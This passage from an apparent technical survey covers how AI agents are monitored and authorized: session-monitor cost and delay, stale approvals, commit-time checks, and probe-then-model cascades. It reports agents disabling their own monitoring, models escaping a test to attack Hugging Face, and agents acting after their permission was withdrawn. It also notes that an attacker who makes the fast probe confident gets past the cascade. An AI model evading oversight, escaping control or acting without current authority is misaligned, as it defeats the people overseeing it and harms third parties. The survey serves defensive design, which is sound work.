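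Reading whole sessions is expensive because they keep growing. If a session has n actions, each adding k tokens to the record, and the monitor rereads everything after every m actions, it reads

$$\frac{k\,n}{2}\left(\frac{n}{m}+1\right)$$

tokens in total. The table shows the result for 1,000 actions of 1,000 tokens each. It assumes that the agent acts every five seconds, that a review takes one minute, and that several reviews can run at once. The average delay is then the latency plus half the time between reviews, the same formula as for the average age of a constraint.

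| Monitor reads the session | Tokens read | Average delay between an action and its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| after every action | 500 million | 1 minute |
| after every 50 actions | 10.5 million | 3 minutes |
| once, at the end | 1 million | 43 minutes |

Reviewing every 50 actions costs about a fiftieth as much as reviewing every action, but adds two minutes of delay. The agent takes 37 more actions during an average delay of three minutes. A session monitor is therefore poorly suited to stopping a single destructive command and works best alongside a blocking check.

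OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That judgement is questionable in one case, where the model ran a command that would have ended every program it had permission to end on its machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out. Scoring severity by outcome makes a monitor look better when a harmful command happens to fail. The test shows an improvement, but its size is unclear because the model didn't always repeat its original behaviour in the replays and OpenAI gave no overall figures.

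The session monitor also brings back some of the problem of human attention, because a person has to decide whether a paused agent may continue. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. Users will probably learn to click through frequent pauses, as they do with permission requests, but they may treat pauses more like plans if they are rare and come with a clear account of what the agent has been doing.

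OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with more layers. It starts with *activation probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical state while it runs. The later layers are, in order, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and people. Probes need very little computation, so the system saves the slowest work for the fewest cases, as auto mode does. It could also share auto mode's weakness if each later layer examines only what an earlier one has flagged. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic, which can reveal what the early layers miss.

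Agents sometimes evade or weaken the review, as in the OpenAI cases described in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### What a late verdict can still prevent

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) presents sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as parts of one defence. They can't replace one another, because what a verdict can still change depends on when it arrives.

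| Form of review | What it can prevent | What it can only discover |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking check on one action | that action | harm that builds up from steps it allowed |
| Session monitor that can pause the agent | the steps still to come | the steps taken before the pause |
| Human review within 30 minutes | the rest of a long task, or misuse of an exposed password | a publication, or a deletion with no backup |
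| Investigation after the event | a repetition | the whole incident |

Each row assumes that somebody or something acts on the verdict. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test of how well they could exploit vulnerable software and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs weeks earlier. OpenAI had weeks to respond, so the speed of the monitor made no difference. Knight Capital's e-mailed warnings had likewise gone largely unread. A monitor that can pause the agent by itself is safer in this respect, because the agent stops even if nobody reads the alert.

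Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards can also be slow and expensive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR's small team had to use AI models to read them, which cost roughly $400,000. The team still had doubts at the end about whether those models had described the agents' behaviour accurately.

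## What happens when a permission outlives the facts it rested on?

Even a correct approval can lead to a wrong action if the facts change before the agent acts. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) gives an example. A team can spend at most 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each ask to make a 1-credit payment at about the same time. The software checks the first request, finds that the total would be 10, and approves it. It checks the second request before the first payment has gone through, so it finds the same total and approves that one too. Both payments go out, bringing the team's total to 11 credits.

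Each check was correct when it ran. The agents pay from different accounts, so a database that only looks for two programs changing the same account finds no conflict. The payments do conflict, because both approvals relied on the team's total and both payments change it. Peng calls this *stale authorization*. Security engineers call the general problem a *time-of-check to time-of-use* gap.

When a person has to approve the payment, the gap can grow from milliseconds to hours. Suppose the first payment needs a manager's approval. The request reaches the manager when the total is 9, and the manager approves it an hour later, after the second agent has spent the last credit. If the software treats the approval as permission to pay, the total again reaches 11. Peng calls this a *stale approval*. If other payments from the same budget arrive at random, once an hour on average, the chance that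 at least one arrives is about 0.06% during a two-second gap and 63% during an hour's wait.

### Failures in real products

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security advisories about approvals in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The developers have fixed all the reported faults.

In five of the 17, a fact changed after the approval. In one case, OpenClaw would still run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. In another, a queued action still ran after the operator had tightened the policy.

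In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval didn't cover what the product did. Cursor could show the user a command while hiding some of its arguments. A Claude Code user could approve a plugin at one exact version and get different code, from a branch with the same name.

Checking again just before the action would have helped with five of the 17 advisories, but the other 12, which were mismatches, needed an approval tied to the exact action. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so these proportions may not hold for other agents.

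Some toolkits for building agents have the same gap. Santos-Grueiro found in October 2026 that LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands toolkit run an approved action without checking whether the approval is still valid.

### Why prompts and monitoring left most of the problem

An obvious response is to tell the agent to be careful, or to have a monitor look for risky sequences of actions. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested both with TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. In 56 of them, the agent reads something, such as a calendar, and later acts as if it hadn't changed. They tried three defences on an agent that ran on GPT-4o:

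- A model rewrote each user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53.
- GPT-4o read the descriptions of the agent's tools and marked pairs in which one tool reads something that the other relies on. A monitor then looked for those pairs. It caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's own solutions, and 14% when the agent planned its own steps.
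- The system fused risky pairs of tools into one, so that the model no longer stopped to think between the two calls. This cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to five. A difference of three runs could easily be due to chance. The 12% is far below the 83% of plans that were vulnerable (55 out of 66), so the two figures evidently count different things.

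Lilienthal and Hong think rewriting did little because the requests were so specific that the agent had few other ways to carry them out. The monitor had only the tools' descriptions, but whether two calls form a risky pair also depends on the task. Reading a calendar before sending a message is harmless if the message has nothing to do with the calendar.

A current model would probably do better than GPT-4o at both jobs. But even if an agent follows an instruction to check again immediately before acting, there is still a short gap between the last check and the action. Fusing the tools shortens that gap and makes an accidental change during it about 24 times less likely. An attacker who can time the change may still manage it within 0.07 seconds.

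Santos-Grueiro tested newer models more directly. In 18 tasks, an agent had to prepare and then make a change on a local service. Its instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. The agent either received no signal, received a notice with the result of its preparation, or could query a status tool. The table shows how many runs, out of 36 unless otherwise stated, completed the task with an unauthorised change.

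| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

The figures for Fable leave out runs that Anthropic's cybersecurity filter refused.

The first column overstates how careless the models were. In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent had no tool that could have revealed the change, so any agent that finished the task acted without authority. In the other 14, the agent could have found the change by rereading the record, but GPT-5.6 Sol still made eight unauthorised changes and Sonnet nine.

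Notices worked very well for the three strongest models, but they had to arrive in time. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, it had sent the change together with the preparation step, before any notice could reach it. The status tool helped only if the model used it, and GPT-5.6 Sol queried it after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12.

Sometimes the model has no chance to notice that the facts behind a permission have changed. In 23 runs with LangChain, the approval arrived after the facts had changed, and the software then carried out the action without giving the model another turn. All 28 unauthorized changes went through. In matching runs, a check at the moment of execution stopped all 28.

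Ordinary measures of success can hide the problem. On three customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, the test withdrew permission just before the first change to a customer's record. Every model except Qwen still made the change in all three tasks and received full marks, because the scorer checks only the final state of the database.

### Three ways to close the gap

The more reliable remedies act where the change takes effect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues for deciding permission at every tool call instead of relying on a broad credential given to the agent at the start. How much this helps depends on what can happen between the permission decision and the action's effect.

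The simplest remedy is to recheck at execution, with the software reading the team's total again just before each payment. If the first payment has gone through, the software finds that the team has spent 10 credits and refuses the second. But if both agents recheck at the same moment, both find 9 and both payments go through. Santos-Grueiro tested rechecking with approvals in one service and support tickets in another. Rechecking caught every approval withdrawn before the recheck and none withdrawn after it.

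Making the check and the effect one indivisible operation removes that last gap. A database can run an instruction such as "add 1 to the total if the result is at most 10" as a single *transaction*, and make any other change to the same total wait. The first agent raises the total to 10, so the second agent's instruction fails. For a file, the operation compares the current version number with the one the reviewer approved and writes only if they match, and no other program can change the file in between.

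Neither remedy is ideal when a manager takes an hour to answer. Keeping a transaction open would block everyone else using the budget. With a recheck at the end, the credit may already be gone and the manager's effort wasted. The software can instead reserve the credit when it sends the request. The amount left for others is then 10 − 9 − 1 = 0, so the second agent gets an immediate refusal. If the manager says no, or the reservation expires, the credit becomes available again. Creating the reservation has to be an indivisible operation too, or two agents could reserve the same credit.

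Reservations work well for money, stock and seats, but they don't help with facts the system doesn't control, such as whether a supplier is under investigation. The software has to recheck those facts before it acts.

### What MasuGate guarantees and what it costs

Peng's system, MasuGate, combines these remedies. An operator writes each rule as a line or two of text, such as "deny a transfer if the team's spending plus this amount exceeds its limit". Each service's engineers declare which facts a rule reads and which facts an action changes. MasuGate then locks those facts, checks the rules, carries out the action and releases the lock. Two teams can make payments at the same time because their payments depend on different totals.

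The guarantee is that the outcome always matches some order in which the actions ran one at a time, with the rules applied immediately before each. Peng calls this *policy-state serializability*. If S_i is the state of the relevant facts before action i, and E_i is the effect of that action, then

$$
S_{i+1} =
\begin{cases}
E_i(S_i) & \text{if the rules allow action } i \text{ in state } S_i,\\
S_i & \text{if they don't.}
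\end{cases}
$$

In the credits example, the state starts at 9. Whichever payment comes first raises it to 10, and the rules then block the other. Neither order leads to 11, so that outcome can't occur. The order must also match real time, so an action that began after another finished must come later.

Peng tested MasuGate with scripted requests and no language models. When 256 payments competed for a budget with room for 50, MasuGate made exactly 50. A conventional rule engine, which received the current total along with each request, let through about 81.

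Whether MasuGate is faster than a system with a single lock for everything depends on how long each action takes. When the actions took no time, MasuGate completed 88.9 payments a second, 13% fewer than the single lock. When each action took 10 milliseconds, MasuGate completed 86.4 a second and the single lock only 52.7, because the single lock made unrelated payments wait for each other. Transactions that engineers had written by hand for one fixed rule were slightly faster than MasuGate in that test, but changing the rule means changing trusted code.

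Pending approvals are harder to handle. In another test, some payments waited one second for approval while other payments competed for the same budgets. The table shows whether the approvals were still usable after the wait, and what share of the other payments went through during it.

| Method | Approvals still usable | Unrelated payments made, 8 teams | 16 teams | 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
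| Lock everything until the answer arrives | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MasuGate, recheck after approval | 0% | 100% | 75.0% | 18.0% |
| MasuGate, lock only the budget concerned | 100% | 100% | 39.1% | 7.5% |
| MasuGate, reserve the amount | 100% | 100% | 56.2% | 12.4% |

Rechecking never let a payment exceed its budget, but it made every approval useless because, in this worst-case test, a competing payment used up the budget behind each one. Reserving the amount kept all the approvals usable and slowed other work less than locking the whole budget. The figures for 64 teams are low partly because of queues in the prototype and because the wait for approval lasted only a second. If a real manager took several minutes to answer, many more of the unrelated payments would probably go through in that time.

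Peng also simulated 256 purchases that drew on shared budgets and stock. With MasuGate, an average of 70.6 purchases went through, all of them valid. With Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, 71.6 went through, but 12.6 of those relied on facts that had since changed. The toolkit's own spending guard enforced the daily cost limit every time. The errors involved team budgets and stock levels, which Peng's set-up checked before the delay but not again when the purchase took effect. The comparison therefore shows the danger of checking only before a delay more than any flaw in the toolkit's rules.

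### One complete justification for the exact action

An action often depends on several facts stored by different services. Santos-Grueiro's *commit-time authorization* requires at least one complete, current justification for the exact action at the moment it takes effect. A justification can have five parts. In the example below, an agent wants to change the status of support ticket 42.

| Part | What must be true when the change takes effect |
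|---|---|
| Grant | the approval is still in force |
| Premises | the ticket is still at the version the approval was for |
| Dependencies | any other step that had to come first is complete |
| Binding | the request is for the approved change to ticket 42 and nothing else |
| Eligibility | nobody has cancelled the task that the request belongs to |

Every justification needs a grant and a binding. The other three parts apply only if the service's policy calls for them.

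All the parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then changes to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 remains in force.

| | Still in force? | Given for version 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | yes | no |
| Approval 4 | no | yes |

A program might check separately whether some approval is in force and whether some approval is for version 8. Both answers are yes, so the program would allow the change, although no approval now in force covers version 8. The two tests differ in the order of "some" and "every":

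$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{separate checks:}\quad & \text{for every part, some justification makes it valid;}\\
\text{commit-time authorization:}\quad & \text{some justification makes every part valid.}
\end{aligned}
$$

To prevent such mixing, each part carries the identifier of the justification it belongs to, and the software rejects any combination with different identifiers. The error can occur without forgery, since both approvals are genuine, but Santos-Grueiro produced it only in constructed cases, so it may be rare in practice. The rule also avoids needless refusals, because the action can still go ahead if someone withdraws one approval while another complete one stands.

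The service that makes the change has to apply this test as part of the change. That is difficult if approvals and tickets belong to separate services, because no single transaction covers both. In that case, the approval service in Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, issues a reservation that permits this one action, once, within a short time. The ticket service uses up the reservation as it makes the change.

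Like a lease, the reservation stays valid until it expires, even if someone withdraws the approval first. A shorter time limit reduces this risk but makes more actions arrive too late. With 16 programs changing different tickets on cloud computers, about 96% of the actions finished within 100 milliseconds, and nearly all within 300. The period in which a withdrawn approval still permits an action can therefore be well under a second, however long the original approval took.

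CommitGate's general-purpose checker took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer on a typical first check than a simpler program that received the same evidence and applied the same rules. That difference doesn't include the time the reservation takes. The whole process, with the reservation, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is still very little for an agent that acts every few seconds.

A refusal need not end the task. In one test, agents had to fix a software bug and publish the result, but their permission to publish to the live system was withdrawn without notice. When the service didn't check the approval, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published there in all 12 of their runs, and the code passed its tests each time. When it did check, none of them could publish there, and in 11 of 12 runs they published to a staging area instead, for which they had separate permission. Their instructions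 had named this alternative, so the result is more evidence for the value of preparing a fallback than for the models' resourcefulness.

### What should carry the version number?

With version numbers, the software only has to compare two numbers in the final check. Two papers from November 2026 attach the number to different things.

*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives a live example in which the permission rests on the version of the file that a coding agent wants to change. One session of the agent reads the file and queues a change for approval. A second session gets its own approval and saves a newer version. When the first change is approved, the software confirms that the user, file location, operation type and permission are all valid, and it overwrites the newer work.

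This happened in the only live run that tested it, so the failure is possible, but one run can't show how common it is. In 300 controlled cases, comparing the file's version with the approved one blocked all 160 outdated changes and allowed all 140 valid ones. Zhang and colleagues add that a time limit can't replace the comparison, because a short limit would reject changes that a person had reviewed carefully and a long one would miss quick edits by someone else.

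Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, instead gives a version number to the full set of things the agent may currently do, including its limits. Suppose a trading agent gets permission for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence about the market then leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the software rejects it because it has the old number, and the agent has to ask again under the new limit. Shajari's prototype did this correctly in tests with a simulated broker.

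The table compares the two numbers when each is the only check.

| What changes while the action waits | File's version | Version of the agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent edits the same part of the file | blocks the action | allows it |
| Another agent edits an unrelated part of the file | blocks it, perhaps needlessly | allows it |
| The agent's spending limit falls | allows it | blocks it |
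| The agent's spending limit rises | allows it | blocks it needlessly |
| Someone withdraws approval for this action alone | allows it | allows it |

Both papers deal with the last case separately. The software that Zhang and colleagues studied already blocks actions that rely on a withdrawn approval. Shajari proposes a second version number for the facts behind individual actions, but the prototype doesn't include it.

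A system can use both kinds of number, but each causes problems if it covers too much. In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, an approval applied to one version of a whole ticket, so the software refused valid changes when someone had edited a field that the agent never read. All five models also sent two approved changes to the same ticket at once, and the first change raised the version number, which made the second approval out of date. When 16 programs tried to change one ticket at the same time, only one succeeded in each round.

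Giving each field or limit its own number would avoid many of these refusals. But someone then has to decide which numbers each action depends on, and may leave one out.

### What a final check can't cover

A final check, like a validity condition, tests only the facts that someone has listed. Commit-time authorization always requires a current approval for the exact action. That requirement covers what the developers had to check in 14 of the 17 advisories, but the other three depended on facts that the policy has to name, such as the contents of a script. MasuGate has the same weakness, because it locks a fact that an action changes only if an engineer has declared that fact.

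MasuGate's guarantee also depends on changes going through the check. If an administrator edits a budget directly in the database, the guarantee no longer holds, even if every agent follows the rules. Outside companies are also a difficulty, because a bank or broker usually can't take part in its customer's transaction. Shajari points out that checking immediately before sending an order narrows the gap but doesn't close it unless the broker also compares the version number. Once the broker has accepted the order, a change in the agent's authority can't prevent it.

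Information is even harder to take back. If an agent sends a confidential record to an outside service for processing and the record's owner then withdraws access, the service still has its copy. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a stored result can also survive the loss of access to its source. The decisive check therefore has to come before the agent sends the data, even if the task's final result comes much later.

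Frequent rechecking also makes more work for the people who give approvals. Suppose that relevant changes arrive at random at a rate r, that each review takes a time W, and that any change during the review means starting again. A review then succeeds with probability e^(−rW), so an action needs an average of

$$e^{rW}$$

reviews. If a ticket changes every half hour on average and a review takes ten minutes, that is 1.4 reviews per action. If a review takes an hour, it is 7.4. Neither Peng nor Santos-Grueiro ran tests with human reviewers, but the testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, so repeated requests could make the approvals themselves less reliable.

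Where reservations are possible, they avoid most of this repetition. Elsewhere, an approval should depend only on the facts that mattered to the reviewer, so that an edit to an unrelated field doesn't cancel it. Zhou and Zhang also describe systems that ask less often. Janus applies standing rules first and can consult the user about actions the rules don't approve, while Prudentia steers the agent towards plans that need fewer approvals. But a standing rule is also a permission, and if it stays in force for months, the facts behind it have much more time to change than those behind a single approval.

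## When is a slower, more careful monitor worth the wait?

A designer can often choose a monitor's latency by changing the model's size or how long it reasons. Longer reasoning usually makes a verdict more accurate, but it also leaves more time for the facts to change. The best reasoning time depends on how quickly accuracy improves compared with how quickly the facts change.

### A model of when to stop thinking

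The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that a verdict is right with probability q(t) if the monitor thinks for t seconds. Relevant changes arrive at random, at an average rate of r per second, as in the earlier formula for how often a constraint is outdated. If any change makes the verdict worthless, its expected value is

$$V(t) = q(t)\,e^{-rt}.$$

The value is highest where its rate of change is zero, which gives the condition

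$$\frac{q'(t)}{q(t)} = r.$$

The left side is the proportional gain in accuracy from reasoning a little longer. The monitor should return its verdict once that gain falls below the rate at which verdicts expire.

As an example, take

$$q(t) = 1 - 0.5\,e^{-t/2}.$$

An immediate guess is right half the time, and every two seconds of thought removes about 63% of the remaining errors. The best thinking time is then 2 ln((1 + 2r)/(4r)) seconds, as long as r is below 0.5.

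| Average time between changes | r per second | Best thinking time | Value at that time | Value after 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 s | 0.001 | 11.0 s | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 100 s | 0.01 | 6.5 s | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 10 s | 0.1 | 2.2 s | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 5 s | 0.2 | 1.1 s | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| 2 s | 0.5 | 0 s | 0.50 | 0.01 |

At r = 0.1, a monitor that reasons for ten seconds is almost always right about the scene it observed. But only 37% of its verdicts still apply when they arrive, so it does worse than an immediate guess. At r = 0.5 or more, no amount of waiting does better than guessing immediately.

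A designer needs only a rough estimate of r. At r = 0.1, stopping after 2.2 seconds gives a value of 0.67, while stopping after 1 second still gives 0.63 and stopping after 4 seconds gives 0.62.

The assumption that an expired verdict is worthless matters more. Suppose instead that the system notices when a verdict has expired and uses a fallback that is right half the time. The value becomes

$$V(t) = q(t)\,e^{-rt} + 0.5\,(1 - e^{-rt}).$$

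At r = 0.1, the best thinking time rises from 2.2 to 3.6 seconds and the value from 0.67 to 0.79. Even at r = 0.5, thinking for 1.4 seconds is now worthwhile. A validity condition with a good fallback therefore makes it more worthwhile to use a slower monitor. If the system doesn't detect that a verdict has expired and still applies it, the verdict may do active harm, and the monitor should respond even sooner than in the table.

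### Blocking, irreversible harm and deadlines

The policy itself causes some of the changes counted in r, and blocking review prevents those. Suppose r is 0.1, with 0.09 caused by the policy and 0.01 by the outside world. If the policy waits, r falls to 0.01, the best thinking time rises to 6.5 seconds, and the value rises to 0.92, but the task makes no progress during the wait. In this example, blocking is better if the loss from each second of waiting is less than about 7% of the value of a correct, current verdict. A coding agent could easily meet that condition, though a drone in flight might not.

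Waiting for the monitor is also more worthwhile when harm is hard to undo. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 90% of those. Each review takes five seconds, and the monitor wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, wasting a minute each time. Reviewing then adds about 5.6 seconds per action, which is worthwhile if a harmful action would set work back by more than about an hour and three-quarters. Review would therefore be wasteful for edits that version control can reverse, but worthwhile for changes to a database with no backup. Li and colleagues give the example of a misapplied surgical tool, which no filter can correct afterwards.

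For systems with a hard deadline, the longest delays matter more than the average delay. Suppose a drone needs a verdict within four seconds. One monitor always takes three seconds. Another takes one second in 90% of cases and 15 seconds in the rest, an average of 2.4 seconds. If r is 0.1, the second monitor's verdicts are current 84% of the time, compared with 74% for the first. But the second monitor misses the deadline in 10% of cases.

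Developers of software filters set their limits in a similar way. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter that checks every request to an AI agent and every response. The target is to finish 90% of calls in less than 100 milliseconds. In tests at different loads, the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and the 90th percentile was 57 to 61 milliseconds. That limit suits a filter whose users would only notice a delay. A drone would need a limit that covers far more than 90% of calls, and a fallback for the rest.

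### Does thinking longer make a monitor more accurate?

In the model, accuracy rises smoothly with thinking time. The evidence for this is mixed, partly because reasoning can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Sinha and colleagues compared immediate answers with step-by-step reasoning on the written air taxi scenes described earlier and on pictures from a driving simulator. In the driving test, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, looked for hazards in the pictures.

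| Model and test | Hazards missed, immediate answer | Hazards missed, with reasoning | False alarms, immediate answer | False alarms, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, air taxi | 3% | 18% | 54% | 28% |
| GPT-4, air taxi | 35% | 11% | 6% | 10% |
| GPT-4V, driving | 3% | 11% | 27% | 10% |

Reasoning improved overall accuracy in all three cases, but only GPT-4 in the air taxi test missed fewer hazards. Without reasoning, it had raised too few alarms and the other two had raised too many, and reasoning brought each closer to a balance. If a missed hazard is much worse than a false alarm, the immediate answers were better in the other two cases.

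The stopping rule gives a rough idea of when GPT-4's reasoning was worth its delay. Its accuracy on the air taxi scenes rose from 79% to 90%, so the extra time has to be less than

$$\frac{\ln(0.90/0.79)}{r} \approx \frac{0.13}{r}.$$

At r = 0.1, that is 1.3 seconds, far less than GPT-4's average of 18.9 seconds. If GPT-4's immediate answer took almost no time, reasoning would have been worth the wait only where relevant changes came less often than about once every two and a half minutes.

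For some questions, a fast detector can rely on past experience instead of reasoning. Sinha and colleagues also asked GPT-4 whether a scene was unusual. The drone's fast detector beat GPT-4 on all three sets of written scenes, even when GPT-4 reasoned first. But the detector's stored normal scenes had to cover enough of what the robot normally encounters. In the driving simulator, a version that compared images had a false alarm rate of 5%. This rose to 57% when its normal images came only from routes where no hazards ever appeared, because it then treated unfamiliar streets as hazards.

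Unlike many newer models, GPT-4 was not trained to reason at length. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested some of these newer models on 1,000 sequences of actions that either stay ethical or end unethically. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. In one example, an agent publishes admissions criteria, revises the scoring weights and discusses which applicants suit which professors. Each step looks proper, but together they set up the process to favour candidates chosen in advance.

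The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B missed 52% of the unethical sequences, compared with 27% for the version that answered immediately. The reasoning version tended to judge each step alone or to trust whatever followed a formal procedure. The smaller Qwen3-8B also missed more when it reasoned (45%, up from 32%), but its warnings became more reliable. If 8% of sequences were unethical, 83% of its warnings would be correct with reasoning, compared with 45% without.

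Reasoning also brought both models' estimates of the likelihood of harm closer to people's. Part of the problem may therefore be how the models turned those estimates into a yes or no, and an operator could adjust for this by acting on lower estimates. GPT-5-mini wrote all the sequences, and real misconduct may look different.

Filters for harmful text show more clearly how quickly the benefit can level off. They are usually measured by F1 score, which falls when a filter misses harmful text or flags harmless text. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) compares three filters with 8 billion parameters each. The paper's own filter, CoLaGuard, learns from written reasoning but replaces it at run time with six internal steps that produce no text.

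| Filter | How it decides | Time per check | F1 score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | at once | 0.11 s | 75.6 |
| CoLaGuard | six internal steps | 0.34 s | 83.8 |
| GuardReasoner | written reasoning | 4.41 s | 83.8 |

The four extra seconds of written reasoning gave no improvement over the internal steps. CoLaGuard scored 80.9 with no internal steps, so about two-thirds of its lead over Llama Guard 3 didn't depend on reasoning at run time. That part of the lead probably comes mainly from better training.

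*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found something similar by training filters on reasoning of different lengths. Reasoning for more than a single sentence brought no significant benefit, unlike in mathematics and programming. But these filters judge a fixed piece of text, and a monitor that has to work out what a command will do to a database may need longer reasoning.

A filter can also adjust how long it reasons. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that estimates after each internal step how likely it is to be ready to decide. It stops when that probability passes a threshold or when it reaches a fixed limit. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 1.6 steps and took 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for GuardReasoner in the same tests. It also scored about one point higher. GuardReasoner took more than five times as long in Sai and colleagues' tests as it did in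 these, so times from different studies are not comparable.

This rule responds to how hard the case is but not to how fast the world is changing. A monitor for a moving robot would need to stop earlier when r is high, even if it could still improve its answer.

More thought can even replace a right answer with a wrong one, which *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls "harmful overthinking". On problems that included competition mathematics, reasoning helped, but stopping at the best point helped much more. A monitor wouldn't know that point in advance, so the result shows the possible gain but not a way to achieve it.

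Cutting a reasoning model off early may produce no answer rather than a rougher one. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gave three reasoning models 100 prompts to judge, half of them adversarial. All three were nearly perfect with a limit of 500 tokens, but when the limit was 16, they used every token on reasoning and returned empty answers. A system that treated an empty answer as "safe" would have let every adversarial prompt through.

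For such a monitor, q(t) is close to a step function that stays at zero until the model finishes and is high afterwards. The operator has to either allow enough time for a complete answer or use a model that answers at once, because a wait that ends before the model finishes produces nothing useful.

### Cascades

Thinking time can vary from case to case. In a *cascade*, a fast check decides which cases reach the slow monitor. Claude Code's two stages and the drone's anomaly detector both work this way, so neither system can have a higher detection rate than its fast check.

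Suppose that 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful. The slow monitor takes 20 seconds and catches 95% of the harmful actions it reviews. The lightweight check flags 80% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. At a more sensitive setting, it flags 95% and 20%, respectively.

| Arrangement | Actions the slow monitor reviews | Time spent on reviews | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
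| Slow monitor reviews everything | 10,000 | 56 hours | 95 |
| Cheap check first | 575 | 3.2 hours | 76 |
| Cheap check first, perfect slow monitor | 575 | 3.2 hours | 80 |
| More sensitive cheap check first | 2,075 | 11.5 hours | 90 |

Making the slow monitor perfect catches four more harmful actions, while making the fast check more sensitive catches 14 more but requires over three times as many reviews. A developer who improves only the slow monitor may therefore see little change in the whole system.

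The average latency of a cascade is also misleading. If the fast check takes 0.05 seconds, the average wait in the second row is 1.2 seconds, but most actions pass almost at once and the flagged ones wait 20 seconds. If review is non-blocking, the most suspicious actions run longest without a verdict.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built a cascade at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its first stage is an activation probe, which gives each request a score. There are two thresholds:

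$$
\text{verdict} =
\begin{cases}
\text{allow} & \text{if the score is at or below the lower threshold,}\\
\text{ask a language model} & \text{if it is between the two,}\\
\text{block} & \text{if it is at or above the upper threshold.}
\end{cases}
$$

When the cascade sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Sending more requests than the optimum to Flash raised the error, probably because Flash overrode correct answers from the probe. The margins of error are wide, so the cascade's lead over Flash is uncertain.

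The error score also reflects the priorities of a public chatbot, because it gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. A robot's designer might want the reverse, and would then set the lower threshold so that more cases reach the slow model.

The cap could matter where the probe's results are weakest. Alone, the probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, while Flash missed 21%. The cascade can recover only the attacks the probe was unsure about. If an attacker learns to make the probe confident that a request is harmless, the larger model never receives it.

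Uncertainty isn't always a good reason to consult the slow model. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) points out that a call can waste computation, and that replacing the probe's score with the larger model's can make the system less safe. Its method uses a separate signal to decide when to delegate, and can guarantee a limit on either the share of cases delegated or the safety risk. In a robot, that decision should also account for time, since even a better verdict is useless after the deadline.

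### Monitors that answer while they are still reading

A conventional monitor reads its input, thinks and then answers, so on a continuous stream it has to choose between waiting for more evidence and answering too soon. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) lets a model read, think and answer at the same time. One process reads each new piece of input and checks whether it matters, while another reasons in the background and a third checks whether that reasoning has reached a conclusion. The processes share the model's working memory, so each can use the others' unfinished work without rereading it as text.

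They tested this system, AsyncLLM, on 34 tasks in which a monitor reads a running program's logs and has to identify a problem, such as a memory leak. The table gives the results for a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters.

| Monitor | Correct | Share of the log read before answering | Processing steps |
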